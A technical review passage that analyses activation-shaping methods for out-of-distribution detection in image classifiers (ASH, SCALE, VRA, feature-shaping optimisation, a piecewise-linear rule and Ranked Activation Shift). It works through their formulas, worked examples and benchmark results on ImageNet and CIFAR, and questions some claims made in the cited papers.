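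Suppose that the same cut-off of 1.8 applies to both images. The stronger image keeps six activations, which account for 18 of its total of 20, so r falls to 1.11 and the factor to 3.04. The weaker image keeps two, which account for 4 of its total of 10, and its factor is still 12.18. After shaping, the remaining activations sum to 54.7 and 48.7. The shared cut-off has removed almost all of the relative difference between the images, because a strongly activated image has more activations above the cut-off and therefore gets a smaller factor. If ID images activate the layer more strongly than OOD images, a shared cut-off removes part of the difference that helps distinguish them.

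This does not explain the results for ASH-B, whose remaining activations add up to s1 with either kind of cut-off. With a shared cut-off, though, ASH-B concentrates s1 on a few units when an image has only a few large activations. With separate cut-offs, it spreads s1 over the same number of units for every image. That may be why separate cut-offs help ASH-B too, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

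### Pruning in earlier layers

Djurisic and colleagues also moved ASH to earlier positions in the ResNet-50. They applied it at the end of each of the four blocks, just before the block's last ReLU. The table shows their results with p = 90.

| Position | Version | Average FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | – | 58.41% | 76.13% |
| Block 1 | ASH-P | 93.55% | 28.57% |
| Block 2 | ASH-P | 70.45% | 62.78% |
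| Block 3 | ASH-P | 63.38% | 75.36% |
| Block 3 | ASH-S | 98.51% | 5.21% |
| Block 4 | ASH-S | 34.69% | 75.83% |
| Penultimate layer | ASH-S | 22.80% | 74.98% |

The results for block 3 fit the redundancy conjecture least well. Removing 90% of the activations there lowers accuracy by less than one point, so by the measure used at the penultimate layer, these activations are even more redundant than the ones in that layer. But removing them makes detection worse. Evidently, removing activations that are unnecessary for classification does not always help the network detect unfamiliar images.

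Scaling is much more harmful than pruning in block 3, where it reduces accuracy to 5.21%. Only a linear layer follows the penultimate layer, so multiplying the activations there by a common factor can change the order of the logits only through the constants b. Activations from block 3 still pass through many layers whose constants and stored normalisation statistics suit inputs of ordinary size. ASH also acts before a ReLU in block 3, where activations can be negative. The total s1 can therefore be smaller than s2, or below zero, so exp(s1/s2) may shrink or enlarge the remaining activations and no longer reflects how spread out the activations are. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether scaling explains the improvement at the penultimate layer.

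Another experiment gives the cleaning idea some support. Djurisic and colleagues applied ASH after the fourth block of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using a detector that ignores logits and scores an image by its distance to the nearest training images in feature space. ASH-S lowered the average FPR95 from 28.49% to 26.90% at the best setting, and helped slightly at every p from 65 to 90. Larger activations do not automatically bring an image closer to the training images, so the argument about larger logits does not explain this improvement. However, the improvement is small, and ASH-B gave mixed results, lowering FPR95 to 21.53% at p = 40 but raising it to 35.12% at p = 65.

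### The call for explanation

Djurisic and colleagues ended their paper with a "call for explanation", inviting other researchers to propose and test reasons why ASH works. They offered to include selected answers in later versions of the paper. In a second call, they asked whether similar pruning would work in other fields, such as language models.

The accuracy figures and ASH-RAND support the claim that classification needs only a small part of each image's representation. But in the comparison of four rules that keep the same activations, and in the experiments with shared cut-offs, detection depends mostly on how large the remaining activations become in one image relative to another. The main missing experiment is a direct comparison between ASH-S and a version that applies the same factor without pruning.

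Xu and colleagues made that comparison in 2023. They attribute the whole benefit to scaling and report that pruning alone makes detection steadily worse as p increases. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), two of whom had worked on ASH, also keep every activation in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and they multiply the logits by the square of s1/s2. They take ASH to have shown that the largest activations hold the information most useful for the task. With the same CIFAR networks, their method has an average FPR95 of 12.13% on CIFAR-10 and 37.55% on CIFAR-100, better than ASH-S on both.

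Pruning is thus unnecessary for good results on these benchmarks, but it is less clear whether pruning is harmful. In the original ImageNet tests, ASH-P removed 60% of the activations without scaling the rest, and the average AUROC rose from 86.17% to 89.04%. This result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that pruning only hurts performance.

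## How SCALE rescales activations, and whether pruning helps

SCALE is ASH-S without the pruning. It uses the same scaling ratio, written here as r = Q/Q_p, where Q is the sum of all of an image's activations and Q_p is the sum of those above the p-th percentile. It multiplies the whole activation vector by exp(r), so the new logits are

z′ = W(exp(r) · a) + b

and the energy score comes from z′ as usual. Small activations affect r, as they do in ASH-S, but here they also stay in the vector. Xu and colleagues use p = 85 on ImageNet, a value they checked on OpenOOD's separate validation images. At that setting, Q_p is the sum of the 307 largest of a ResNet-50's 2,048 activations.

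The ratio r measures how evenly an image's activity is spread over the units. It equals 1 if the activations above the percentile make up the whole total, and it approaches 1/(1 − 0.85), or 6.7, if all activations are nearly equal. It carries no information about how strong the activity is, because doubling every activation doubles both Q and Q_p. (This assumes that no activation is negative, which is true of ResNet-50 but not of many newer networks.)

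### The effect on classification

If every constant in b is zero, SCALE multiplies all of an image's logits by exp(r), which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Xu and colleagues go further and describe unchanged accuracy as guaranteed, on the grounds that SCALE only applies a linear transformation to the features. This is not strictly true when the constants differ between classes, because SCALE multiplies Wa but not b. If class i leads class j by z_i − z_j, it keeps its lead only if

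z_i − z_j > (1 − exp(−r)) · (b_i − b_j)

Because r is at least 1, the factor in front of the constants is at least 0.63, so SCALE removes most of their influence on the decision. For example, suppose Wa is (2.0, 2.3) for two classes and b is (0.5, 0). The original logits are (2.5, 2.3), so the network predicts class 1. With r = 2.5, the logits become (24.9, 28.0), and the network predicts class 2.

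Such reversals must be rare in the networks tested, or cancel out. In the OpenOOD tests, the ResNet-50 classifies 76.18% of ImageNet images correctly with or without SCALE, and a difference of 0.01 points would be about five images. The DenseNet-101 networks also have the same accuracy to two decimals either way, 94.53% on CIFAR-10 and 75.04% on CIFAR-100. Another table in the paper gives 76.13% for the ResNet-50 with SCALE, but Djurisic and colleagues report the same figure for the network without shaping, so the difference from 76.18% probably reflects a different evaluation.

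Accuracy is therefore effectively unchanged for these networks, though this is not guaranteed for others. By comparison, ASH-S lowers accuracy to 75.51% on ImageNet and 71.65% on CIFAR-100. The difference matters only if a system classifies with the shaped activations.

### A separate temperature for each image

With b at zero, the new energy score is

S′ = log( exp(e^r · z_1) + … + exp(e^r · z_K) )

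Like any energy score, it lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log K. If z_max is the largest original logit, this means that

e^r · z_max ≤ S′ ≤ e^r · z_max + log K

For a thousand classes, log K is 6.9, which is small once e^r · z_max reaches the hundreds, so SCALE's score is close to the largest logit multiplied by e^r.

The table compares two images, each with a largest logit of 5. The first is the image from the ASH example, whose activations are fairly even. The second has most of its activation in two units.

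| | Even activations | Concentrated activations |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | (4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (6, 5, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Q | 20 | 15 |
| Q_p at p = 80 | 8 | 11 |
| r | 2.5 | 1.36 |
| exp(r) | 12.18 | 3.91 |
| exp(r) × 5 | 60.9 | 19.6 |

If the other logits are well below 5, both images have an energy score near 5 before scaling. Scaling raises the scores to about 61 and 20, and the difference between them comes entirely from how the images' activations are distributed.

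SCALE can be read as choosing a temperature for each image. The general form of the energy score is T · log Σ exp(z_k/T), where the temperature T is normally the same for all images. Multiplying the logits by e^r is the same as dividing them by T = e^(−r), which is 0.08 for the image with even activations and 0.26 for the other. But SCALE leaves out the general form's multiplication of the logarithm by T. This wouldn't change the rankings if all images shared one temperature, but with a different temperature for each image, it is why the two example images score so differently. With the multiplication, the score would lie between z_max and z_max + T · log K, so both would score close to 5 again.

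Because only rankings matter, we can also take the logarithm of e^r · z_max, which gives r + log z_max when the largest logit is positive. An increase of 0.1 in r therefore offsets a drop of about 10% in the largest logit. For a ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana report an average unshaped energy score of 17.2 on ImageNet images and 12.3 on OOD images. A difference of 0.33 in r changes the scaled score by a factor of 1.4, which is the ratio between these two averages.

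Xu and colleagues compare SCALE with temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides every image's logits by one shared temperature. On ImageNet, temperature scaling has an AUROC of 77.14% on near-OOD sets and 87.56% on far-OOD sets, while SCALE reaches 81.36% and 96.53%. They take this as evidence that the scaling factor needs to vary between images. However, the two methods also use different scores, since the benchmark's version of temperature scaling uses softmax confidence.

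The bounds on S′ imply that if SCALE multiplied every image's logits by the same large number, it would rank images almost as the largest logit does. Using the largest logit as the score gives an AUROC of 76.46% on near-OOD sets and 89.58% on far-OOD sets, barely better than the energy score's 75.89% and 89.47%. Nearly all of SCALE's improvement over the energy score must therefore come from differences in r between images.

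### The argument from rectified Gaussians

For SCALE to work, ID images should tend to have a larger r than OOD images. Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this, using the kind of model Sun and colleagues used for ID images in ReAct. They assume that an image's activations are independent draws from a rectified Gaussian with centre μ and width σ. In this model, both ID and OOD activations follow such a distribution, but μ/σ is higher for ID images.

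Their proposition states that, under these assumptions, there is a range of percentiles for which

Q_p/Q is smaller for ID images than for OOD images.

The largest activations make up a smaller share of the total in ID images than in OOD images. Since r is the inverse of this share, ID images have a larger r, and scaling increases their activations by a larger proportion. Pruning should instead bring ID and OOD scores closer together, because it removes a share of the total, 1 − Q_p/Q, that is larger for ID images.

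The published proof relies on two approximations. It drops one term from the average activation, and it replaces a fraction with a first-order expansion that is accurate only when μ/σ is large. Neither is necessary. Write γ for μ/σ, p for the percentile as a fraction, and m for the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1 − p. For an image with many activations, the share of the total that lies above the percentile is close to

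Q_p/Q = (γ(1 − p) + φ(m)) / (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ))

where φ and Φ are again the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Differentiating with respect to γ shows that the share falls as γ rises whenever

φ(γ)/Φ(γ) < φ(m)/(1 − p)

Both sides are values of the function φ(x)/(1 − Φ(x)), with x = −γ on the left and x = m on the right. This function increases with x, so the inequality holds exactly when m > −γ, which is when the percentile cut-off μ + mσ is positive. A higher μ/σ therefore gives a larger r at every percentile with a positive cut-off.

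At p = 85, for example, an image with μ/σ = 1 has an r of 2.83, and one with μ/σ = 0.5 has an r of 2.26. SCALE multiplies their activations by 16.9 and 9.6.

The result holds within the model, but it concerns the total activation, not the energy score. To extend it to the score, Xu and colleagues borrow ReAct's argument that changes in the logits are proportional to changes in the activations. This treats all units as interchangeable. In a trained network, an ID image's largest activations probably match the weights of its own class, and its small activations may add little to the largest logit or even lower it. Pruning could then remove a large share of the image's total activation while barely reducing its score. The proposition therefore gives a much weaker reason to expect pruning to hurt than to expect scaling to help.

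### How well the model fits ImageNet

Xu and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption with a chi-square test, which measures how far the observed values depart from a fitted Gaussian curve. The p-value (unrelated to the percentile p) is the probability of a departure at least that large if the assumption is true. Its average over images was 0.296 for ImageNet, 0.262 for SSB-hard, 0.181 for NINCO, 0.155 for OpenImage-O, 0.099 for Textures and 0.083 for iNaturalist. All six averages exceed 0.05, so they conclude that the assumption is reasonable.

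That conclusion is too favorable to the Gaussian assumption. If the assumption held for every image, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and would average about 0.5. All six averages are well below that, so many images must depart from the Gaussian curve, and the far-OOD images depart most. The curve may still be a useful approximation, since the argument depends only on the direction of a difference.

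The assumption about μ/σ has better support. In this ResNet-50, the ratio was lower on every OOD set than on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues had found that a few units in the same type of network responded very strongly to OOD images, which would lower the ratio because a few very large activations increase the spread more than the average. However, these measurements come from before the ReLU, while SCALE computes r after it. A histogram of r itself shows ImageNet and iNaturalist clearly apart, although iNaturalist is one of the easier OOD sets.

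The choice of p also affects the results. The table gives SCALE's AUROC at seven percentiles, with the unshaped energy score for comparison.

| p | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| 65 | 79.31% | 94.43% |
| 70 | 79.83% | 95.02% |
| 75 | 80.41% | 95.61% |
| 80 | 81.01% | 96.17% |
| 85 | 81.36% | 96.53% |
| 90 | 80.14% | 96.20% |
| 95 | 73.40% | 93.28% |

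Performance improves up to p = 85 and then drops quickly. At p = 95, SCALE is worse than no shaping on the near-OOD sets.

Xu and colleagues explain the drop with C(p), their name for the right-hand side of the inequality above, φ(m)/(1 − p). They say that the proposition needs a high C(p) to hold, and that C(p) falls rapidly beyond about p = 95. But the formula they print always rises with p. It gives 1.55 at p = 85, 1.75 at p = 90 and 2.06 at p = 95. Their other explanation, that Q_p becomes unreliable when it depends on few activations, is more plausible. At p = 95, Q_p depends on about 102 activations.

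Another, simpler reason may be that r varies more between images as p rises. In the rectified-Gaussian model, an image with μ/σ = 1 gets a factor 1.8 times as large as one with μ/σ = 0.5 when p is 85, but 5.1 times as large when p is 95. Differences in r then outweigh differences in the largest logit, so the detector loses much of the information in the logits. Detection would suffer most on near-OOD sets if their images have activations spread like those of ID images.

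### Using the ratio in training

Xu and colleagues also use r during training, in a method called intermediate tensor shaping (ISH). ISH fine-tunes a trained network for ten more epochs, or passes through the training data. The network computes its outputs as usual, but each image's contribution to the update of the last layer's weights W is multiplied by exp(r), so images with a larger r have more influence. The other layers receive ordinary updates. With SCALE applied at test time, ISH raised the ResNet-50's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 81.36% to 84.01% and its far-OOD AUROC from 96.53% to 96.79%. Ten more epochs without the reweighting gave 82.67% and 96.24%, so about half of the near-OOD gain comes from the extra training. ISH also had slightly lower classification accuracy than this control, 76.74% against 76.84%. Training with AugMix, a data augmentation method, for 180 epochs in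 total gave a similar near-OOD AUROC of 83.55% and a higher accuracy of 77.64%.

### Testing the condition on other networks

All the evidence for a higher μ/σ on ID images comes from one ResNet-50. Guglielmo and Masana tested this condition on the four main OpenOOD setups, where it failed in three, and also measured Q_p/Q directly. In the setups where the condition failed, Q_p/Q was lower on OOD images than on ID images at most percentiles, so the ID images had more concentrated activations and a smaller r.

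The three failures are evidently the setups that use a ResNet-18. OOD images have weaker top-ranked activations than ID images in those networks, but stronger ones in the ImageNet ResNet-50. Guglielmo and Masana suggest that this pattern depends more on the network than on the dataset.

If the theory is right, scaling should hurt detection and pruning should help it wherever the condition fails. To check this, the next table uses their results to show how much each method changes the energy score's average AUROC, in percentage points. ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes.

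| Setup | μ/σ higher for ID? | Pruning only (ASH-P) | Scaling only (SCALE) | Both (ASH-S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | No | −0.53 | −4.82 | −7.10 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | No | +0.19 | +1.14 | +1.37 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | No | +0.51 | +2.78 | +3.00 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Yes | +1.41 | +6.39 | +5.65 |

In every row, the theory predicts the sign of one effect correctly and the other incorrectly. On CIFAR-10, scaling hurts as predicted, but pruning, which should help, does not. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, pruning helps as predicted, but so does scaling, which should hurt. On ImageNet, scaling helps as predicted, but so does pruning, which should hurt. The pruning effects on the two CIFAR datasets are smaller than the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence. The gains from scaling on ImageNet-200 are stronger evidence against the theory.

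The percentile may account for part of this. Guglielmo and Masana report each method at its best setting, and they note that the choice between pruning and scaling matters little at percentiles where the gap is close to zero. A well-chosen p could therefore limit the harm from scaling, but that would not explain why scaling helps. It may also matter that the condition compares averages over whole datasets, while detection errors come from the images whose scores overlap. ID images could have a smaller r on average but a larger r among those difficult cases, though nobody appears to have measured this.

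Results on CIFAR-10 support the view that the network matters more than the dataset, because SCALE helped one network and hurt another on the same OOD sets. With the DenseNet-101 that Xu and colleagues used, SCALE raised the AUROC from 93.99% to 98.72% on SVHN and from 86.43% to 94.97% on Textures. With the ResNet-18 that Guglielmo and Masana used, SCALE lowered the AUROC from 91.79% to 84.91% on SVHN and from 89.47% to 83.93% on Textures.

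### Pruning on its own and with scaling

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the condition holds, so pruning should reduce performance, and Xu and colleagues report that it does. As p increases, AUROC falls steadily with pruning alone but rises until p = 85 with scaling alone. The AUROC of ASH lies between the two. They conclude that the benefits of ASH come only from scaling and that pruning is harmful.

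Two sets of results contradict the second half of this conclusion. In the original ASH experiments, Djurisic and colleagues found that removing 60% of the activations raised the ResNet-50's average AUROC by almost 3 points. They found a similar gain with MobileNetV2, from 84.91% to 87.34%. Guglielmo and Masana later reported a rise from 84.03% to 85.44% with a ResNet-50 on the newer OpenOOD sets.

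The papers may disagree about pruning because they test different percentiles. Pruning might help at moderate percentiles and lose that benefit at higher ones. Xu and colleagues tabulate SCALE only from p = 65 upwards, and if their pruning curve starts there too, it would show the decline but not the earlier improvement. This would reconcile the measurements with each other but not with the theory, which predicts that pruning reduces the separation at every percentile with a positive cut-off. The choice of OOD sets cannot explain the disagreement, because pruning helps on both the older and the newer suites. The choice of layer cannot explain it either, because all three papers prune the penultimate layer.

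The detailed ImageNet results from Guglielmo and Masana also show how the effect of pruning on the plain energy score (ASH-P minus energy) compares with its effect when scaling is already applied (ASH-S minus SCALE). The figures are again changes in AUROC, in percentage points.

| OOD set | Pruning without scaling | Pruning with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | −0.18 | −2.65 |
| NINCO | +0.96 | −0.86 |
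| iNaturalist | +1.80 | −0.29 |
| Textures | +2.86 | +0.25 |
| OpenImage-O | +1.61 | −0.13 |
| Average | +1.41 | −0.74 |

Pruning helps on four of the five sets without scaling, but only on Textures with scaling. So Xu and colleagues' claim that pruning is detrimental is mostly right about ASH-S on this network, but wrong about pruning in general. They make that claim without qualification in their abstract, but in their list of contributions they claim only that pruning may hurt detection in some scenarios.

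In both columns, pruning does worst on SSB-hard, whose classes are closely related to the training classes, and best on Textures. Small activations may therefore help to tell an unfamiliar class from a similar familiar one, but add mostly noise when the image is a surface pattern. In their own tests, Xu and colleagues also found that ASH-S has a slightly higher AUROC than SCALE on Textures for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though SCALE has the better average each time.

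The two columns may also differ in how much they prune. In the original ASH experiments, the best percentile on ImageNet was 60 for ASH-P but 90 for ASH-S, because ASH-S uses the same p to choose which activations to remove and to compute r. A high p may be useful for computing r but remove too many activations. Setting the two percentiles separately, for example computing r at p = 85 while removing only the smallest 60% of activations, would show whether light pruning improves SCALE.

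## Shaping rules derived from an objective or from training data

ReAct, ASH and SCALE each use a hand-designed shaping rule with one percentile to choose. Other methods derive the rule from an explicit objective or from statistics of the training activations. An explicit objective makes it clearer what the resulting score estimates. The three objectives below all measure separation between ID and OOD data, not the density of ID data alone.

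### VRA: moving the averages apart

*VRA* (Xu, Lian et al., 2023) treats the shaping rule as an unknown function g that acts on each activation separately. According to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie et al., 2026), VRA's objective is to move the average shaped activations of ID and OOD data apart while keeping g(a) close to the original activation a. Without the second requirement, g could widen the gap by multiplying every activation by a huge number.

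If the second requirement is an average over ID activations, g minimises

E_ID[(g(a) − a)²] − 2λ · (E_ID[g(a)] − E_OOD[g(a)])

where E_ID and E_OOD are averages over ID and OOD activations, and λ sets how much the separation counts. We can solve this separately for each value of a, which gives

g(a) = a + λ · (1 − p_OOD(a)/p_ID(a))

Here p_ID and p_OOD are the densities of single activation values. The rule lowers values that are more common on OOD images and raises values that are more common on ID images. With λ = 0.5, an activation of 2.0 that is three times as common on OOD images as on ID images becomes 1.0, and an activation of 0.7 that is half as common on OOD images becomes 0.95. If the penalty instead gives all activation values equal weight, the correction is λ · (p_ID(a) − p_OOD(a)), which has the same sign as the original correction at every activation value.

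The exact solution requires p_OOD, which is unknown in advance, so the practical version, VRA-P, approximates that solution with two limits. It sets activations below the lower limit to zero, leaves those between the limits unchanged, and clips those above the upper limit to that limit. This suits OOD data in which very small and very large activations are both unusually common.

VRA-P's limits for the ImageNet ResNet-50 are 0.5 and 1.0. The upper limit is the same as ReAct's, so VRA-P is ReAct with pruning added. Based on the percentiles that Sun and colleagues report for this network, VRA-P removes about 65% of ID activations, clips 10% and leaves a quarter unchanged.

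Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran both rules on the same network. On the older four-set suite, adding pruning lowered the average FPR95 from 30.70% to 25.49%. Most of the drop came from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 45.83% to 21.47%, while on SUN and Places it rose by 3 to 4 points. Pruning had also helped most on Textures when Guglielmo and Masana tested it without clipping.

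VRA-P needs no OOD data to run, but someone must choose its two limits. On CIFAR, they are the 60th and 95th percentiles of the training activations.

### A multiplier for each range of activation values

Zhao and colleagues optimise the largest logit instead of the activations. They divide the activation values into K = 100 intervals of equal width, from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile of the training activations. For each image, I_k is the sum of activations times weights that units with activations in interval k contribute to the largest logit. The I_k add up to the largest logit, apart from the constant b and the few activations outside the range.

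Shaping multiplies every activation in interval k by a number θ_k. The best multipliers maximise

Σ_k θ_k · (E_ID[I_k] − E_OOD[I_k]), subject to Σ_k θ_k² = K

The constraint again rules out multiplying everything by a huge number. The solution makes each θ_k proportional to the difference in brackets, so an interval gets a large multiplier if it contributes much more to the largest logit on ID images than on OOD images.

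The following invented example has three intervals.

| | Small activations | Medium | Large | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, ID | −1 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Average contribution, OOD | −0.5 | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Difference | −0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Best multiplier | −0.21 | 1.67 | 0.42 | |
| Multiplier from ID data alone | −0.22 | 1.32 | 1.10 | |

The best multipliers widen the gap between the average ID and OOD logits from 4.5 to 7.2. Making each multiplier proportional to the ID contribution alone, as in the last row, still widens the gap to 6.5.

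The derivation assumes that shaping does not change which class has the largest logit. In the ResNet-50, shaping changed that class for 6.8% of a sample of training images. The assumption does little harm, since a version that updates the class as it goes performs almost identically. A more serious limitation is that the objective includes only the gap between the average ID and OOD scores, not the spread around those averages, although the overlap between the scores depends on both.

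Zhao and colleagues computed the multipliers for the ResNet-50 with iNaturalist as the OOD data. The curve is negative for small activations and declines for large ones. ReAct's multiplier is 1 up to its limit c and c/a for an activation a above it. VRA-P's is the same except that it is 0 below the lower limit. They conclude that these hand-made rules approximate the optimal one, based on a visual comparison of curves for one network and one OOD set. ASH does not fit the framework because it treats the same activation value differently in different images, so they could compare only its average effect.

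The negative multipliers help explain why pruning can work. Activations below 0.5 tend to be multiplied by negative weights for the top class, and on average these weights are more negative on ID images than on OOD images. Removing small activations therefore tends to raise the largest logit more on ID images, and reversing their sign raises it further. The theory behind SCALE, which is based only on the total activation, does not account for this effect.

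### Leaving out the OOD data

A detector designer usually has no OOD data, so Zhao and colleagues tried iNaturalist photographs, Gaussian noise images and uniform noise images as substitutes. They also tried dropping the OOD term. The table gives averages for the ResNet-50 over eight OOD sets (the older four plus Species, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and MNIST), with the largest logit as the score.

| OOD data used to compute the multipliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
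|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 61.56% | 80.92% |
| iNaturalist | 42.09% | 88.13% |
| Gaussian noise | 42.05% | 88.20% |
| Uniform noise | 42.36% | 88.02% |
| None | 41.84% | 88.11% |

The choice makes almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues explain this by comparing the average contributions on ID and OOD images as two vectors of K numbers. On OOD sets that resemble the training data, the two vectors should point in nearly the same direction. On clearly different sets, the OOD vector should be short. They argue that subtracting the OOD vector hardly changes the direction of the ID vector in either case.

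The argument is weakest for the hardest OOD sets, because subtracting two nearly equal vectors leaves a remainder that can point almost anywhere. For ImageNet-O, a set of natural images that mislead classifiers, the OOD vector has length 0.91 when the ID vector is scaled to length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99. Their difference is about 0.10 along the ID vector and 0.13 perpendicular to it, so it points roughly 50 degrees away from the ID vector. For iNaturalist, the same calculation gives about 12 degrees.

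Using the actual OOD data instead of none changes the AUROC by less than half a percentage point on seven of the eight datasets, but raises it from 59.33% to 70.19% on ImageNet-O.

The version without OOD data needs only training images. The number of intervals, K, has little effect. Ten or fewer intervals give most of the improvement, and even a single interval, which only removes activations outside the percentile range, gives a large part of it. The gains on other networks are less clear. Averaged over eight ImageNet networks, shaping raises the AUROC from 77.82% to 83.23% but lowers the FPR95 only from 66.28% to 65.53%. Averaged over three CIFAR-10 networks, it worsens the FPR95 from 36.41% to 40.17%.

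This version comes closest to using an ID density. When the intervals are narrow, the multiplier for activation value a is proportional to

a · w̄(a) · p_ID(a)

where w̄(a) is the average top-class weight that such activations meet. The curve therefore falls at high values partly because high activations are rare on ID images, whatever OOD images do. But p_ID(a) is the density of single activation values pooled over all units, and it only sets a multiplier. The score is still a weighted sum of activations, not an estimate of how probable the whole activation vector is.

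### An information-theoretic loss

Mondal and colleagues replace the gap between averages with a measure that compares whole distributions. Their 2026 paper extends one they presented at the ICML conference in 2025. They replace each activation a with a random number ã, drawn from a Gaussian with centre μ(a) and width σ(a). The curve μ is the counterpart of an ordinary shaping rule. The loss to minimise is

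−[KL(ID‖OOD) + KL(OOD‖ID)] + α · [I(a; ã) − β · I(ã; Y)]

The first bracket contains Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences between the distributions of ã on ID and OOD data. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The second bracket is an information bottleneck, a standard way to compress data while keeping the information needed for some purpose. I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity contains about another, and Y records whether the input is ID or OOD. The bottleneck favors an ã that contains little information about a but much about Y, and α sets its weight.

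In a simple case from the paper, ã is m · a plus noise with standard deviation 1, and the ID and OOD activations follow Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres 1 apart. Each KL divergence is then m²/(2(1 + m²)), and I(a; ã) is ½ · log(1 + m²).

| m | KL divergence | I(a; ã) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.31 |

A larger m improves the separation, but by less and less, while the compression penalty keeps growing. The best m is therefore finite.

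The KL divergence measures how easily ID and OOD data can be told apart, and by the data-processing inequality no transformation of a can increase it. In the example, it never exceeds 0.5, its value for the original activations. Without the bottleneck, leaving the activations unchanged would therefore already be optimal, so the shape of μ comes from the demand for compression. Mondal and colleagues say that the bottleneck is necessary because the features could otherwise be arbitrarily far apart, which is not quite right, since the divergence is bounded even without it.

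If shaping cannot add information, it probably improves detection because the energy score makes poor use of the information in the activations and shaping partly compensates. The theory does not cover this because it leaves out the score, as Mondal and colleagues acknowledge.

The loss also does not change if we add a constant to ã or reverse its sign, so it cannot explain why larger shaped activations should count as evidence that an image is familiar, as they usually do in the energy score. It can still explain why a rule merges a range of activations into one value, as clipping and pruning do.

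### How the best curve depends on the assumed OOD data

To compute μ, Mondal and colleagues assume that the units are independent, that the same curve applies to all of them, and that ID activations follow a Gaussian. They try three distributions for OOD activations. The first is also Gaussian. The second is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. The third is based on the inverse Gaussian distribution and puts most OOD activations where ID activations are rare.

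| Assumed OOD distribution | Small activations | Large activations | Similar existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, large α | Rising curve | Flat | ReAct |
| Gaussian, small α | Rising curve, sometimes from below zero | Falling | Zhao and colleagues |
| Laplace or inverse Gaussian | Zero, then a jump | Flat or falling, depending on α | VRA, ASH |

The best rule thus depends on what the OOD data are like. Clipping appears under all three assumptions when compression is strong, but pruning appears only when the OOD distribution has heavier tails. Mondal and colleagues infer that ReAct implicitly assumes Gaussian OOD activations, while VRA and ASH assume heavy-tailed ones. ASH fits this account less closely because its cut-off and scaling vary from image to image.

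They also tested when strong compression helps, by adding five levels of noise to ImageNet images and treating the noisy images as OOD. The best curve for noisier images applied more compression. This fits the original argument for ReAct, that clipping removes erratic spikes.

Their histograms of real activations support some of the assumptions. In the ResNet-50, ID activations look like the positive half of a Gaussian and OOD activations like the positive half of a Laplace distribution, the case where pruning should help. In a MobileNetV2, both look like Laplace distributions, and none of the three cases covers that combination.

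The finding seems to conflict with that of Zhao and colleagues, who derived almost equally good rules from photographs and from noise. But their objective uses only the average contribution from each interval, and these averages pointed in similar directions for most OOD sets. Mondal and colleagues vary the whole distribution and choose its parameters freely. The best curve can therefore depend strongly on the OOD distribution in theory but vary little between common test sets. ImageNet-O shows that the dependence can still matter in practice.

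These objectives also differ from density estimation because they depend on the OOD distribution. VRA's solution depends on the ratio of the ID and OOD densities, Zhao and colleagues start from a difference between two averages, and Mondal and colleagues use divergences between the two distributions. In all three, changing the OOD distribution can change the best rule even if the ID distribution, and therefore the density of ID activations, stays fixed.

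### The tuned piecewise-linear rule

For their main results, Mondal and colleagues replace the computed curves with a piecewise-linear function (PLF) that is flexible enough to approximate all the curves above. It has three segments, a possible jump and seven parameters. They search for the parameters that best separate ID images from a set of OOD validation images, so the theory supplies the family of curves and the rule is then selected using labelled ID and OOD examples. In the OpenOOD experiments, this search evaluates 100 settings, 80 of them random.

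The table compares rules on the ResNet-50 and the eight OOD sets, all with the energy score.

| Rule | What must be chosen or computed | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | Nothing | 60.97% | 81.01% |
| ReAct | One limit | 42.29% | 86.54% |
| Zhao and colleagues, ID data only | Average contributions on training images | 39.75% | 88.56% |
| VRA-P | Two limits | 37.97% | 88.58% |
| PLF | Seven parameters, tuned on noise images | 35.82% | 89.36% |
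| ASH-S | One percentile | 34.70% | 90.25% |

ASH-S outperforms PLF, the best of the rules that apply one curve to every activation. A shared curve cannot adjust the scale separately for each image, and this adjustment accounts for most of the gain in ASH-S and SCALE.

The CIFAR figures on the older test sets are somewhat optimistic because tuning and testing draw on the same datasets. The OOD validation images come from iSUN, one of the eight test sets, and the ID validation images come from the CIFAR test splits.

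On OpenOOD, which provides separate images for tuning, PLF averages 89.00% AUROC on ImageNet. Mondal and colleagues rank it first on that benchmark and note that it is the only one of the 21 methods they compare to place in the top three on all four benchmarks. But their comparison omits SCALE. With the same ResNet-50 and test sets, Guglielmo and Masana measured 90.42% for SCALE and 89.68% for ASH-S, each at its best settings.

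Mondal and colleagues also tested PLF on images that belong to the training classes but have unusual styles, corruptions or adversarial changes. These images are ID under the class-based definition, so flagging them is a different task from OOD detection. PLF's average AUROC was 71.23%, compared with 69.04% for the plain energy score and 71.73% for temperature scaling.

### Ranked Activation Shift

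Guglielmo and Masana's Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) uses neither an objective nor OOD data. It replaces each activation with the average ID activation of the same rank. RAS computes these averages in advance by sorting the activations of each training image and averaging the sorted lists.

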